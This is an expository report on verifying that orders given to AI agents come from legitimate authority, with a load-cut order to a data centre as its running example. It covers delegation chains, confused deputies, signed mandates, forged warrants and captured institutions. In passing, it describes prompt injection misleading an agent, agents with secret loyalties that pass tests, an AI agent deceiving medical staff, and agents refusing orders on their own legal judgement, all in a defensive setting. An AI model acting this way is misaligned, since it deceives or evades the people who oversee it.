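The agent might instead ask for a cut of 40 megawatts with the same three links. The regulator's limit allows that, but the chain still breaks the third condition. A macaroon would permit the cut, since it applies the strictest limit anywhere in the list. Under the four conditions above, the data centre would refuse it, which is probably the better choice here. A link that widens the regulator's limit means that someone at the grid operator has made a mistake or that an attacker has the operator's key, and the data centre should find out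 which before it acts on anything else from that source.

A link can't be wider than the one before it in any respect. If link 2 had allowed only 20 megawatts but run until February, it would also have been invalid. To check whether "this site" is narrower than "northern region", the gate needs a map of which sites are in that region. Requirements for human approval must carry over too. In *Mandato*, a design for signed permissions (Racioppi, 2026), a delegate can add conditions but not drop them, and an action that needs a person's confirmation at one level can't become automatic at the next.

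Even a perfect check of each chain can't detect when several chains together exceed a limit. Suppose the regulator had allowed 400 megawatts across the region, and the grid operator gave each of two agents a limit of 400. Both chains would pass, and the agents could together cut 800 megawatts. To prevent this, the sites would need a shared running total, or the grid operator would have to divide the 400 megawatts between its agents. Racioppi lists combining quotas with delegation as an unsolved design question. The per-site limit in the load-cut chain avoids most of the problem because each gate can enforce it alone.

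### The confused deputy

The data centre's agent also has authority of its own. Its owner might let it switch up to 100 megawatts between the grid and the generators for maintenance. If the dispatch agent asks for a cut of 60 megawatts and the gate checks only whether the data centre's agent may switch that much, the gate will allow it. The dispatch agent will then have exceeded its own limit of 40 megawatts by using the data centre agent's authority.

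Security engineers call a program that someone tricks in this way a confused deputy. The computer scientist Norm Hardy gave the classic example in 1988. A company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory that also held the company's billing records. A user without access to that directory asked the compiler to save debugging output under the billing file's name. The compiler had the right to write there, so it overwrote the records. The system did not track whether the compiler was acting on the company's permission to write statistics or on the user's request to write output.

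The data centre can prevent the simple version of this by making its agent attach the chain of delegations to each request it makes on someone else's behalf. The gate then checks the request against both the chain and the agent's own permission, so the lower of the two limits, 40 megawatts, applies.

But injected text could persuade the agent to leave out the chain and call the cut maintenance. The owner should therefore not give the agent a standing permission for 100 megawatts. Instead, the owner could issue a permission only when staff have scheduled maintenance, and have it expire when the work ends. Biometric Update reports that NIST's tenets combine several measures to stop confused deputies: explicit delegation, minimal permissions, rules kept separate from the agent, and access decisions made by deterministic code. Any one of these alone would leave a gap. For instance, deterministic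 code would approve the maintenance request if the standing permission existed.

The trick is also hard to spot afterwards. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* describes a scenario in which an agent with too many privileges acts under a trusted identity and the audit logs look legitimate. The scenario comes from guidance that six national cybersecurity agencies published in May 2026. A log entry of "data centre's agent, 60 megawatts, permitted" would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the trick, so the gate should log the chain along with the action.

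### Who has to sign a link

An investigator who later reads such a log needs to know that the recorded links are real, even if someone has stolen one of the keys. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares three ways to record which agent gave a task to which. In all three, the company that runs each agent signs a record for that agent's part of the work.

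- In a signed list, each record contains a hash of its parent, the record of the agent that delegated the task. Only the company that received the task signs the link.
- In a Merkle chain, each record contains a single hash that summarises all the records before it. Again, only the recipient signs.
- In a jointly signed graph, both companies sign any link between them. The signatures cover the whole of the new record and a hash of the parent.

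When no key has been stolen, all three designs expose missing, moved or altered records. Liu and Yu also considered a thief who has the recipient's key. Suppose the distribution company that runs the local wires keeps such records, and someone steals its key. The thief can write a record of a cut, name a published order of the grid operator as its parent, calculate the hash and sign. This always works in the signed list and the Merkle chain because they don't require the grid operator's signature, which the thief would have to forge in the jointly signed graph.

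All three designs, including the graph, accept the false link if the thief has both companies' keys. They also let a thief with one company's key rewrite the most recent links inside that company, where no outsider signs.

| Measurement | Signed list | Merkle chain | Jointly signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| False parent, recipient's key stolen | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Average time to check a chain of depth five | 0.024 ms | 0.073 ms | 0.499 ms |
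| Average time for a complete live task | 826 ms | Not tested | 813 ms |

Liu and Yu also gave the checking programs 27,000 deliberately damaged chains, and the programs accepted none. This tests whether the code follows the design, but not whether the design overlooks some attacks. In the live tasks, one agent found another through its A2A Agent Card, and the second called a tool and wrote a text with a small Llama model. The researchers ran 30 tasks with each version. A task took 771 milliseconds without any records, and the graph added about 5%. The graph was slightly faster than the list, probably by chance, since it requires an extra signature. In another test, on three Amazon servers in separate data centres, all 1,000 valid chains passed, and checking each one took an average of 5 milliseconds. The researchers ran all the servers, so the tests did not include delays between real companies.

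The larger drawback of joint signing is that the delegating company must be online when the link is created. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the delegation fails. In the three-hop chain for the load-cut order, each delegator signs its link in advance, which already prevents a recipient from inventing a parent. The recipient's signature would add proof that it accepted the task, which could matter in a dispute over why a site had not cut its load. It wouldn't help if someone stole the dispatch agent's key, because the thief could still issue orders within the agent's limits.

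### Mandates that lawyers can read

A court or an auditor may also have to read these delegations, and few lawyers can interpret an OAuth token. Racioppi, of the Italian company Hyperlabs, models Mandato on the contract of mandate in Italy's Civil Code, under which one person acts in the name and on behalf of another. People in Italian local government and electronic trust services supplied requirements for the design.

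A mandate in this system is a signed file that specifies the principal, the agent, how long the mandate lasts, and whether the agent may delegate further. It also lists the tools the agent may use and, for each one, the permitted values, any quota, and one of three levels of oversight: automatic, subject to a person's confirmation, or forbidden. For the load-cut order, a mandate could allow the dispatch agent to order cuts of up to 20 megawatts automatically and require an engineer to confirm larger cuts, up to 40 megawatts.

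In Racioppi's design, the gate is a proxy, and the agent's tools accept connections only from it. The rules can use only simple tests, such as whether a number falls within a range, so a person can follow why the proxy allowed or blocked an action. When a mandate requires confirmation, the engineer sees the relevant clause next to the proposed action. The proxy records every decision in a hash-chained log, and an outside timestamping service regularly certifies its latest state. If the principal later approves an action that the proxy blocked, the approval becomes a new entry and the entry for the blocked action stays.

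Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi has published a plan for measuring its speed and reliability but no results. Courts have not yet decided whether signing such a file counts as a legal act of delegation. The design covers only mandates from a single authority. An agent with mandates from several organisations could face conflicting quotas, and a withdrawal in one organisation might not reach the others. This is a serious gap for an order that passes from a regulator to a grid operator to a data centre. Each mandate also depends on a verified identity for the principal, such as an official electronic seal, so the data centre still needs a way to confirm that the key at the start of the chain belongs to the regulator.

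## Proving that a key speaks for a public office or institution

Suppose the load-cut order has a valid signature and a certificate for "National Energy Regulator". A fraudster could register a company under a name very similar to the regulator's and get a genuine certificate for it. Even if the key is the regulator's, the person using it may have left last week or work in a department that licenses power stations and has no authority to order load cuts.

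To confirm that an order signed with a given key comes from a public office entitled to give it, the data centre needs a register of public offices, a record of who holds each office and which keys they sign with, and a statement of the orders each office may give. It also has to trust whoever maintains these records. Most countries already have the information, but in statutes, official gazettes and staff lists that a program can't easily search.

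### Credentials for offices and the people in them

Many governments issue certificates to their staff. US federal employees carry smartcards with key pairs, and their certificates lead back to a root key that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for the Federal Public Key Infrastructure. A data centre that installs this root key can check that a signature came from the card of a named employee at a named agency. When the employee leaves, the agency revokes the certificate, and the successor gets a new card. But the certificate usually gives no job title, so it doesn't show whether the signer is the agency's head or an accountant.

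The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) distinguishes electronic signatures, which people make, from electronic seals, which organisations make. Technically, both can be digital signatures. A seal is "qualified" if the organisation makes it with a certified device and has a certificate from an approved provider, which must first check the organisation's identity. Courts presume that a file with a qualified seal is unaltered and comes from the organisation named in the certificate.

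Each member state publishes a signed "trusted list" of the providers it has approved. The European Commission publishes a signed list of these lists, and uses the EU's Official Journal to publish the certificates for checking it. A verifier starts with those certificates and works down to the national list, the provider, and finally the regulator's certificate. The lists also record when a provider gained or lost its approval, so a court can check a seal years later.

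A seal belongs to the regulator itself, so it stays valid when the leadership changes. But the regulator has to cut off the former chair's access to the sealing device, and outsiders can't see whether it has done so.

The verifiable legal-entity identifier (vLEI) covers both organisations and people. It builds on the legal-entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks and financial regulators use to identify the parties to a trade. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, holds the root of trust and approves issuers. An issuer gives an organisation, such as a regulator, a credential that ties its LEI to its key. People at the organisation can then get credentials for their roles. The issuer has to confirm that a person holds an official position, such as chief executive, but the organisation can issue credentials for other roles, such as shift supervisor,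 without the issuer.

When someone leaves, the organisation has their role credential revoked and keeps its own credential. The vLEI also protects how keys are replaced. Whenever an organisation publishes a public key, it also publishes the hash of the next one. A thief who steals the current private key can sign with it, but can't replace it with a key of their own because the new key wouldn't match the published hash.

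| Method | Root of trust | What it shows | When the office-holder changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US staff certificate | Federal root key run by the GSA | A named person works for a named agency | The agency revokes the old certificate and issues another |
| EU qualified seal | Commission's list of trusted lists | The file comes from a named organisation | The seal stays valid, and the organisation changes who can use it |
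| vLEI role credential | GLEIF's root identifier | A named person has a named role in an organisation | The issuer of the role credential revokes it |

None of these normally shows which orders an office may give. A vLEI credential could prove that someone is the regulator's duty director, but not that a duty director may cut 40 megawatts at an ordinary site but none at a hospital. EU law provides for signed "attestations of attributes", which could state a person's power to represent an organisation. Somebody would still have to turn the statutes into limits that a program can compare with an order.

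### Looking up the load-cut order

Suppose a public registry keeps all the records, and publishes a signed copy every hour. The data centre has installed the registry's root key. A new chair took over the regulator at noon on 9 January, and on 14 January the register contains these entries:

| Record | Entry | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Office | No. 104, national energy regulator | Since 2011 |
| Holder | Old chair | Until 9 January, 12:00 |
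| Holder | New chair | From 9 January, 12:00 |
| Key | No. 31, for live load-cut orders; the new chair signed this entry on 10 January | 10 January to 10 April |
| Power | Cut a site's grid power by up to 50 MW for up to 6 hours; hospitals, emergency call centres and waterworks exempt | Version 4, from 1 January |

When the load-cut order arrives, the gate looks it up in its latest copy:

1. It checks the registry's signature on the copy and makes sure that the copy is recent enough.
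2. It finds the office by its number, since names can be confusingly similar, and confirms that the office still exists.
3. It finds key 31 under that office. The key is for live load-cut orders and was valid at 18:00 on 14 January.
4. It checks who signed the entry for the key. The new chair did so on 10 January, a day after taking office.
5. It finds the power that the order cites. Version 4 is in force, 40 megawatts is below the limit of 50, and 18:00 to 22:00 is less than six hours. The site is not exempt.

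The first four steps expand step 2 of the verifier's checks, and the fifth belongs to step 7. The gate reads its own copy of the register, so it doesn't need a connection to the registry during the storm, but it can miss a change made within the last hour.

The fourth step can catch a former office-holder. If the old chair signed an entry for a new key on the afternoon of 9 January and the registry accepted it by mistake, the gate would still reject the key. Orders the office gave before noon remain in force because they came from the office rather than from the person who held it.

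If the old chair could use the previous load-cut key, the regulator should replace that key too. Otherwise the old chair could sign an order on 12 January and date it 8 January, because the signer chooses the date inside the order. A ten-minute order would already have expired, but an order that runs for months would look like a genuine order from the old chair's time in office. The gate should therefore require a timestamp from an outside service for long-running orders.

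A thief with the registry's key could still forge entries. The country could limit the damage by having the official gazette sign the list of offices and powers, and the registry sign only the list of holders and keys. A thief with only the registry's key could then list a false key for the regulator, but couldn't raise the 50-megawatt limit. The registry could also record each new entry in a public log, as companies that certify websites already do, and the regulator could watch the log for keys it never requested.

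### Forged warrants

The best evidence on what happens without such a register comes from court and police orders for technology companies to hand over users' data. When police want someone's email, they order the provider to do the search instead of searching themselves, much as the regulator orders the data centre to cut its own load, so the provider has to decide whether the order is real.

*WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes how orders for user data work in the US federal system, based on interviews with law enforcement agents, prosecutors, judges, court clerks and companies' legal staff. Prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena, which no judge reviews, to get a customer's name and billing details. They need a court order for records of who wrote to whom, and a search warrant for the messages themselves. Google received 61,402 requests for user data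 from US government bodies in the first half of 2024, or more than 300 a day.

In September 2023, Verizon received a forged search warrant and gave a woman's address to her stalker. Criminals have offered to impersonate police for $100 to $250 as part of an online "Warrant/subpoena service". Ukani and colleagues quote a former Justice Department lawyer as saying of companies that receive such documents, "as long as it looks right, they'll comply".

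Forging a convincing warrant takes little skill. A forger can download a real one from the federal courts' public database, use an ordinary PDF editor to replace the target's email address, and change the creation date in the file's metadata. They can then send it by fax or post to companies that accept these, or from a hacked police email account.

Large companies run online portals where police officers register before they submit orders. The United States has no central register of its more than 1.2 million sworn officers, so each portal has its own ways to judge whether an applicant is genuine, such as checking for a known police email domain. An attacker who has taken over a police mailbox passes that check.

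A company often can't confirm an order with the court either, because courts keep most of these orders secret to protect investigations and clerks may not answer questions about them. Companies sometimes contact the law enforcement agent or prosecutor for clarification, but if they use the contact details in a forged order, they may reach the forger.

### Why courts cannot simply sign the file

An ordinary digital signature on the PDF of a warrant doesn't fit the way US courts work, because a clerk adds the case number and often a stamp after the judge signs. These harmless additions would invalidate the judge's digital signature. The case number isn't legally necessary, but police like to have it because they think companies will balk at a warrant without one.

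Many orders also pass through paper. A clerk may print a draft, have the judge sign it in ink and scan it, and a federal agent may then fax it. A digital signature stored in the original file is lost in the process. Each of the 94 federal districts handles orders in its own way, and Ukani and colleagues found that some federal agents had filed screenshots of orders with their open browser tabs visible.

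WarrInt therefore protects the words of the order instead of the file:

1. When the clerk files the signed order, software uses text recognition to record every word and its position on the page.
2. The software compresses this record and signs it with the judge's or the court's private key.
3. It prints the record, the signature and a certificate for the key as one extra page of dense barcodes. Ordinary QR codes would have needed five pages for the longest order in the study.
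4. The company's software reads the barcodes, checks the signature, and runs text recognition on the order as it arrived. It corrects for pages that a scanner has tilted or enlarged.
5. It draws a box around every difference. A legal analyst can point at a box to see the original wording, and decides whether the change matters.

A person does the last step because the software only detects differences in the text. It can't distinguish a harmless stamp, such as an added case number, from a changed target, such as a replaced email address.

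### How well WarrInt works

Ukani and colleagues collected 257 federal orders, using 127 to develop WarrInt and 130 to test it. To simulate forgeries, they replaced email addresses and other identifiers with random ones. In a harder test, they changed a single letter to one that text recognition often confuses with it. Across both sets of orders, on screen and after printing and scanning, WarrInt missed 3 of 640 changes, or about 0.5%.

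The three misses were in two documents. In one, WarrInt did not flag a change from "agent" to "agcnt", either on screen or in the scan. In the other, it did not flag an "i" that had become an "l" in the scan. Each identifier appeared twice and WarrInt flagged the other occurrence, so a careful analyst would have caught every forgery.

False alarms were rare when the order stayed digital, at about one in fifty pages. Printing the order and scanning it at low resolution raised the average to about two per page. Nine in ten pages had six or fewer, but one page had 69, mostly because the software grouped words into lines wrongly. Ukani and colleagues examined 100 scanned orders with at least one false alarm and found that 20 had one on an identifier. In eight of those, the software had read "@" as "a". Analysts typically spend only a few minutes on each order, and nobody has tested how well they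 work with the boxes.

The prototype also doesn't link the signer's key to an office. It prints the public key with the barcodes but includes no certificate showing whose key it is, so it would accept a warrant that a forger had signed with their own new key. The full design needs a certificate system for the federal courts, and they don't have one. The Justice Department already gives each federal prosecutor a smartcard with a certificate, and Ukani and colleagues would like judges to have their own keys too. As a stopgap, each district could use a single key.

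Even with certificates, the signature would show only that the clerk's software had processed an order under the judge's name, not that the judge had read those exact words. The design also assumes that clerks are honest, and it can't stop an officer who lies to a judge to get a real warrant. It doesn't cover fake emergency data requests, which involve no court order.

While only some courts use the system, a forger can easily imitate one that doesn't, because a court in any district can issue a warrant for stored email. A forger can also imitate a court that does use the system and leave out the barcode page, which works unless the company knows that the court always includes one. The register should therefore record the date from which each office signs all its orders, so that a gate can reject any later unsigned order in that office's name.

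The regulator can avoid most of these difficulties by sending the load-cut order as data from the start. If the grid operator later needs to add a reference number, it can do so in a separate part with its own signature. The regulator's text then stays intact, and the gate needs no analyst to judge whether a change matters.

### A US bill to require signatures

In July 2021, U.S. Senators Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse introduced the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* to change how courts authenticate their orders, but Congress did not pass it. The bill covered wiretaps, search warrants, orders to remove online content and several other kinds of order to third parties. It cited existing law, which already treats unsigned subpoenas from the cybersecurity agency CISA as invalid.

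Under the bill, NIST would have drafted a signature standard within two years. At least one district court in each judicial circuit would have had to start signing orders two years after the standard was ready, and every federal court after four. Six years after the standard was ready, federal courts would have had to stop issuing unsigned orders of these kinds, although the judiciary could have extended this deadline to eight years. Even if Congress had passed the bill in 2021, companies might have had to deal with unsigned orders until 2029 or 2031.

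Each court would have decided which of its staff could sign. The GSA would have offered a free signing service so that courts didn't have to guard long-term keys themselves. Anyone who received an order could have checked it online. The service would have suited a small county court with no computer security staff, but a break-in at the GSA could have let someone forge orders from every court that used it.

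The bill also covered outages. If one court's system failed, the Attorney General could confirm that an order was authentic and have someone deliver it in person. The Justice Department would publicly list the affected courts, so a company could check whether an outage explained the missing signature. If five or more courts were affected, the Chief Justice could suspend the signature requirement for 30 days at a time. Once the system was working again, whoever had obtained the order had to send a signed copy.

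After the transition, a company could have ignored an unsigned order without being punished for contempt. If it obeyed one, it would have lost some of its legal protection against lawsuits from customers. These rules would have largely closed the gap that forgers can exploit while only some courts sign their orders. The data centre needs a similar rule, because its operator may hesitate to program a gate to refuse unsigned orders if a court could later fine it for ignoring a real one.

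Ukani and colleagues doubt that the United States will adopt a national system soon, given how independent its courts are. Officers could not swear to their evidence by telephone until more than thirty years after the federal rule on search warrants took effect in 1946.

### How the EU authenticates orders for data

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543*, known as the e-Evidence Regulation, has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It lets a court or prosecutor in one country order a company's representative in another to produce a user's data. Previously, such requests usually went through the other country's authorities. According to the European Commission, this could take up to 120 days under one procedure and took ten months on average under another.

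The court or prosecutor fills in a standard form, signs it, and certifies that its contents are correct. The form has fields for the issuing office, the recipient, the user and the type of data, much like the load-cut order. The regulation calls this order a "certificate", which is different from a certificate for a key. If sent through the official transmission system, the order must have a qualified signature or seal. The company can check the signature or seal against the trusted lists, and Ukani and colleagues note that ordinary PDF software can do this.

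A valid signature doesn't show that the signer is allowed to demand the data. HaystackID's *The eight-hour clock starts today* explains that a prosecutor can approve an order for a customer's name and address, while an order for the content of messages needs a judge or court. Each country must therefore tell the Commission which authorities can issue, approve or send orders, and the Commission must publish this information.

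The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025) adds a machine-readable database of these authorities, including, where relevant, the area in which each has power. The Commission runs the database, and each country must keep its own entries complete and up to date. This is close to the register that the load-cut order needs, but it lists authorities rather than every judge who works for them. The rules provide for automated queries by courts, prosecutors and EU bodies, but not by the companies that receive the orders.

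A company normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching* explains that within that time the company must confirm that the form is complete and authentic, work out which data the order covers, and spot possible conflicts with other laws. If an error or omission in the form prevents the company from complying, it can ask for a correction, and the deadline doesn't apply until it gets one.

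For most orders for message content, the company's own country also gets a copy and can object. It ordinarily has ten days to object, and the company must wait during that time before sending the data. In an emergency the country has 96 hours, but the company must send the data within eight. If the country objects after that, the court or prosecutor has to delete the data or restrict its use. This at least partly reverses the disclosure, but an objection four days later can't reverse an action such as a power cut.

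### How ready the transmission system is

The legal duties began before all the countries were ready. Conventus Law counted eleven member states that had adopted the necessary national laws by August 2026, including Denmark, which is outside the regulation. Portugal's law followed on 20 August, according to Morais Leitão's *E-Evidence package* (2026). But Noerr's *The E-Evidence Act* (2026), citing the Commission's overview, counted only three states implementing the rules that day. The two counts probably use different criteria.

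Some countries had not yet told the Commission which authorities could issue orders. In informal guidance, the Commission called it risky for courts and prosecutors in those countries to issue any. Even if a judge there had a valid qualified signature, a company would find no entry showing that the judge's court may issue the order.

Every country relies on JUDEX, the Commission's software for the transmission system. In June, Germany's federal police told companies it was "highly likely" that JUDEX would not be available in every country on 18 August. Goodman (2026) reported in *EU e-Evidence is live today. Here's what actually changed* that no public list showed which countries were connected. Goodman works for Kodex, which sells companies an alternative channel for receiving orders.

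When the system isn't available, courts and prosecutors can send orders another way, and the deadlines still apply. The alternative must be secure and let the recipient establish that the order is authentic, but the article that requires a qualified signature or seal covers only documents sent through the official system. An emergency order could therefore arrive by email with weaker proof of its origin and still be due within eight hours. HaystackID advises companies to treat such an order with the same suspicion as any other unauthenticated police demand. Requiring a qualified signature on every electronic order, whatever the channel, would make these orders much easier to verify.

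Once the system is fully running, each country should keep its part available at least 98% of the time, not counting planned maintenance. That allows about 175 hours of faults a year. A company with ten days to respond can usually wait for a repair, but a single long fault could outlast an eight-hour emergency deadline. The load-cut order allows ten minutes, so the gate needs the regulator's register entry and the keys for checking it before the order arrives.

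## When a valid signature comes from a disputed or captured institution

An order that no site should obey can still pass all of the gate's checks. Suppose the government replaces the energy regulator's board by decree on the night of 13 January, and a court suspends the decree the next morning. At 18:00 the replacements, who still have the signing device, order the 40-megawatt cut. Key 31 is still valid in the register and the order is within the regulator's limits, so the gate lets it through. Requiring a quorum of duty officers wouldn't help if the replacements can appoint the officers.

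Sometimes two bodies each have a claim to authority. The dismissed board might move to another city, ask for a new key and forbid the cut. The registry would have to list one board or the other, so its record-keeping clerks would in effect decide who runs the regulator.

Undisputed office-holders can also exceed their powers. The lawful chair might order a cut at a data centre that hosts a critical newspaper, citing a shortage that doesn't exist. The gate can compare 40 with 50, but it can't check the motive because no field in the order records it.

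Central banks keep reserves abroad and move them by authenticated message, so a coup or a divided government can leave a foreign bank with the same problem as the data centre.

### Myanmar's reserves in New York

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. It arrested the elected leaders, installed a new central bank governor and detained the reformist deputy governor. On 4 February, someone acting in the central bank's name tried to move about $1 billion that the bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The generals appeared to be firmly in control of the central bank, so the request would probably have passed a check of whether it came from the bank.

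The New York Fed's systems blocked the transfer automatically, according to *US blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty US$1 bil Fed account* (2021), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. One source said payments involving Myanmar got extra scrutiny because an international body had put the country on a money-laundering watch list the year before. The first safeguard therefore worked for a reason unrelated to the coup. US officials then stalled until President Biden issued an executive order on 11 February, which gave the New York Fed legal authority to hold the money indefinitely. The order (Federal Register, 2021) counts the central bank as part of Myanmar's government.

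A routine filter and deliberate delays kept the money in place for a week. The US president then made the lasting decision, so the New York Fed did not have to rule on Myanmar's constitution. The bank's compliance manual already had a procedure for such situations, under which its lawyers contact the State Department, when appropriate, about events that could change who controls an account.

US law also has a formal procedure, added by Congress in 1941 and set out in the Federal Reserve's *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits*. A foreign state's accredited representative tells the Secretary of State who may dispose of the state's property. If the Secretary accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the Federal Reserve bank, a payment on the person's order is "conclusively presumed to be lawful", and the bank has no further liability for it. The bank then knows whose orders it can follow,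 but this depends on whom the US government recognises, which may not be the person entitled to the post under the other country's law.

The generals' rivals did not get the money either. In 2022, the exiled National Unity Government sought US approval to use the frozen reserves to back a digital currency. Bloomberg's *Myanmar coup exiles seek virtual currency* (2022) called this a long shot. Holding the reserves was fairly safe, since they would still be there when somebody settled who had authority over them.

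### Libya's central bank and its payment codes

In Libya, a pause did much more damage. Oil brings in about 97% of the country's export earnings, and by law the money goes through the central bank, which pays state salaries and finances imports. Sadiq al-Kabir had run the bank since 2011 but fell out with the prime minister over spending. On 12 August 2024, as armed groups gathered around the bank, the US envoy warned that Libya could lose access to international financial markets if the bank's leaders were replaced by force, according to Libya Update's *US envoy to Libya* (2024).

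On 18 August, Libya's central bank announced that kidnappers had taken its head of information technology from his home, and it suspended operations until his release (DW, *Libya central bank halts operations over employee abduction*, 2024). Winer, a former US envoy to Libya, writes in *Brokering a solution to the Libyan Central Bank crisis* (2024) that the man held the passwords to the payment systems, and dates the kidnapping to 16 August.

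Also on 18 August, the Presidential Council issued decrees replacing Kabir and appointing a new board. The two legislative chambers, the House of Representatives and the High Council of State, rejected the decrees and said that only they could choose the governor. The new board gained control of the building, but Kabir left the country with the staff who could operate the payment systems.

Kabir also kept the bank's website, while the new board posted on the bank's verified Facebook page, as McDowall (2024) describes in *Libya central bank showdown risks spiralling into wider crisis*. On 28 August, the board publicly asked Kabir for the codes it needed to make transfers. He told Libyan banks to ignore instructions from people "impersonating" board members.

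A foreign bank that took orders from whoever held the codes would have obeyed Kabir that week. But by early September the new board said it had regained control of every system, according to Libya Al-Ahrar's *New CBL board says it has restored all systems*. One report said the board had the codes for SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The same foreign bank would then have obeyed the board, although nobody had settled who the lawful governor was.

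Some foreign banks wanted more than the right codes before they would deal with the central bank. At the end of August, the US State Department said that some had paused transactions until the bank's "legitimate governance" was clearer, as quoted in Libya Herald's *U.S. calls for steps to maintain the credibility of the CBL* (2024). In *Banks Not Bullets*, Fishman (2024) judged that normal foreign relations were unlikely to resume without an internationally agreed settlement, whoever had the codes. On 12 September, Kabir told Reuters that the new board was running domestic payments but that more than 30 foreign institutions had suspended all dealings, according to The New Arab's *Libya still cut off from foreign banks, ousted central banker says* (2024). Kabir wanted his job back, and the board had denied such reports, but the State Department's statement supports at least part of his account.

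The two chambers resolved the dispute under an existing rule, Article 15 of the 2015 Libyan Political Agreement, which gives both a say in appointing the governor. They signed a deal on 26 September after UN-led talks. According to the UN mission, UNSMIL, 112 members of the High Council signed in favour of the nominees, and the House endorsed them unanimously on 30 September with 108 members present. A new governor, neither of the rivals, took office on 2 October. During the dispute, eastern factions shut down oil production, and some banks were unable to pay state salaries.

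Foreign governments sometimes reject an appointment made by the body with the formal power to make it. In 2014, an internationally recognised parliament in eastern Libya named its own central bank governor. The incumbent, Kabir, kept the SWIFT codes, and Western governments declined to recognise his rival, according to New Lines Magazine's *How Libya's Central Bank Chief Survived a Decade of Conflict*.

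### Refusing, delaying and referring an order

If the institution behind an order is in doubt, a gate can refuse the order, delay it or refer it. After a refusal, the sender has to issue a new order. A delayed order stays pending, with no decision made. Referring an order means putting a specific question to someone named in advance and then acting on the answer. US officials delayed the Myanmar transfer until the president decided what to do.

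The data centre should refuse the load-cut order if a court has already ruled against the people who sent it. Delaying is no more cautious, because the order expires at 18:10 and holding it past then amounts to refusing it without giving a reason. A referral at 18:01 is unlikely to bring an answer in time, so the data centre should ask who may sign for the regulator as soon as it hears of the decree, many hours before any order arrives.

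### Obedience to the law above the official

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building agents that serve their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order even from the head of the office it works for. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its principal and seems worth the risk.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) are most concerned about AI agents in government, because the usual deterrents work on people, not on AI agents. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the state is immune,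 and the agent deceived the medical staff. They therefore propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. They also suggest that Congress fund AI agents in government only if the agents pass a test of obedience to the law.

A law-following agent at the regulator might refuse to draft the cut aimed at the newspaper. One at the data centre might notice that a court had suspended the decree. Both could catch abuses that the gate misses, because the gate applies only rules already written into code.

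But someone has to interpret the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own interpretation could act on radically unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore improper influences, so the agent could not treat an act as legal just because a judge takes bribes or the president might grant a pardon. Predicting is easy once a court has suspended the decree, but much harder before it rules. Many rules that bind the executive also never come before a court, so the agent has few rulings on which to base a prediction.

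Better legal knowledge doesn't remove this difficulty. OpenAI's older o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. The proceedings also discuss whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose, a question on which excellent lawyers disagree. Legal systems handle such disagreements through appeals, but current methods of training models have no equivalent, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. In the United States, a legal requirement for law-following agents also raises a constitutional question, because the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think the requirement could survive this objection, but they want a watertight argument first.

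An agent that judges legitimacy also has a lot of power. If seventy-five sites use the same model and it wrongly decides that the regulator's board is illegitimate, the sites will fail to make 3 gigawatts of cuts in a real shortage. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar danger in letting a single judge change how every law-following agent reads the law. They suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such disputes first.

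The data centre's operator can limit this power further by letting the agent hold and refer an order on legal grounds but never approve one. An attacker could still use injected text to persuade the agent that a lawful order is illegal, so the agent should have to cite the ruling or statute it relies on. A person can then check the citation and release the order if it is lawful.

### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

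People who seize an institution normally need its staff to cooperate. During South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, some commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace their staff with agents loyal only to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into agents that behave well in tests, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

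The replacements at the regulator would need engineers to choose the sites and prepare the orders, and those engineers could refuse. If agents do this work instead, there may be no one left to refuse. The data centre's own agent could also have a secret loyalty. The gate would stop that agent from cutting power without a valid order, but a captured regulator can supply one.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to prohibit their models from assisting coups, both in the models' specifications and in contracts with governments. Independent groups would test whether the models can be made to break these rules, and auditors would search the models, their training data and the training code for hidden loyalties. Security would have to hold even against the developers' own executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it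 to stage a coup. A similar rule for a power grid would cap the total load that one office can order disconnected in an hour, though the gates would need a shared count to enforce it.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup might be strong enough to cancel the safeguards first. They reply that no leader can remove certain safeguards alone, such as government oversight of developers or technically enforced terms of service. Others become harder to remove if they work efficiently and people understand the reasons for them. Leaders may also never think of seizing power if no clear opportunity arises.

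This reply is most convincing for safeguards controlled by people who don't answer to the leader. Terms of service may protect less than they appear to. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, so a company may have no way to see that a ministry is breaking its terms.

### Signatures from independent institutions

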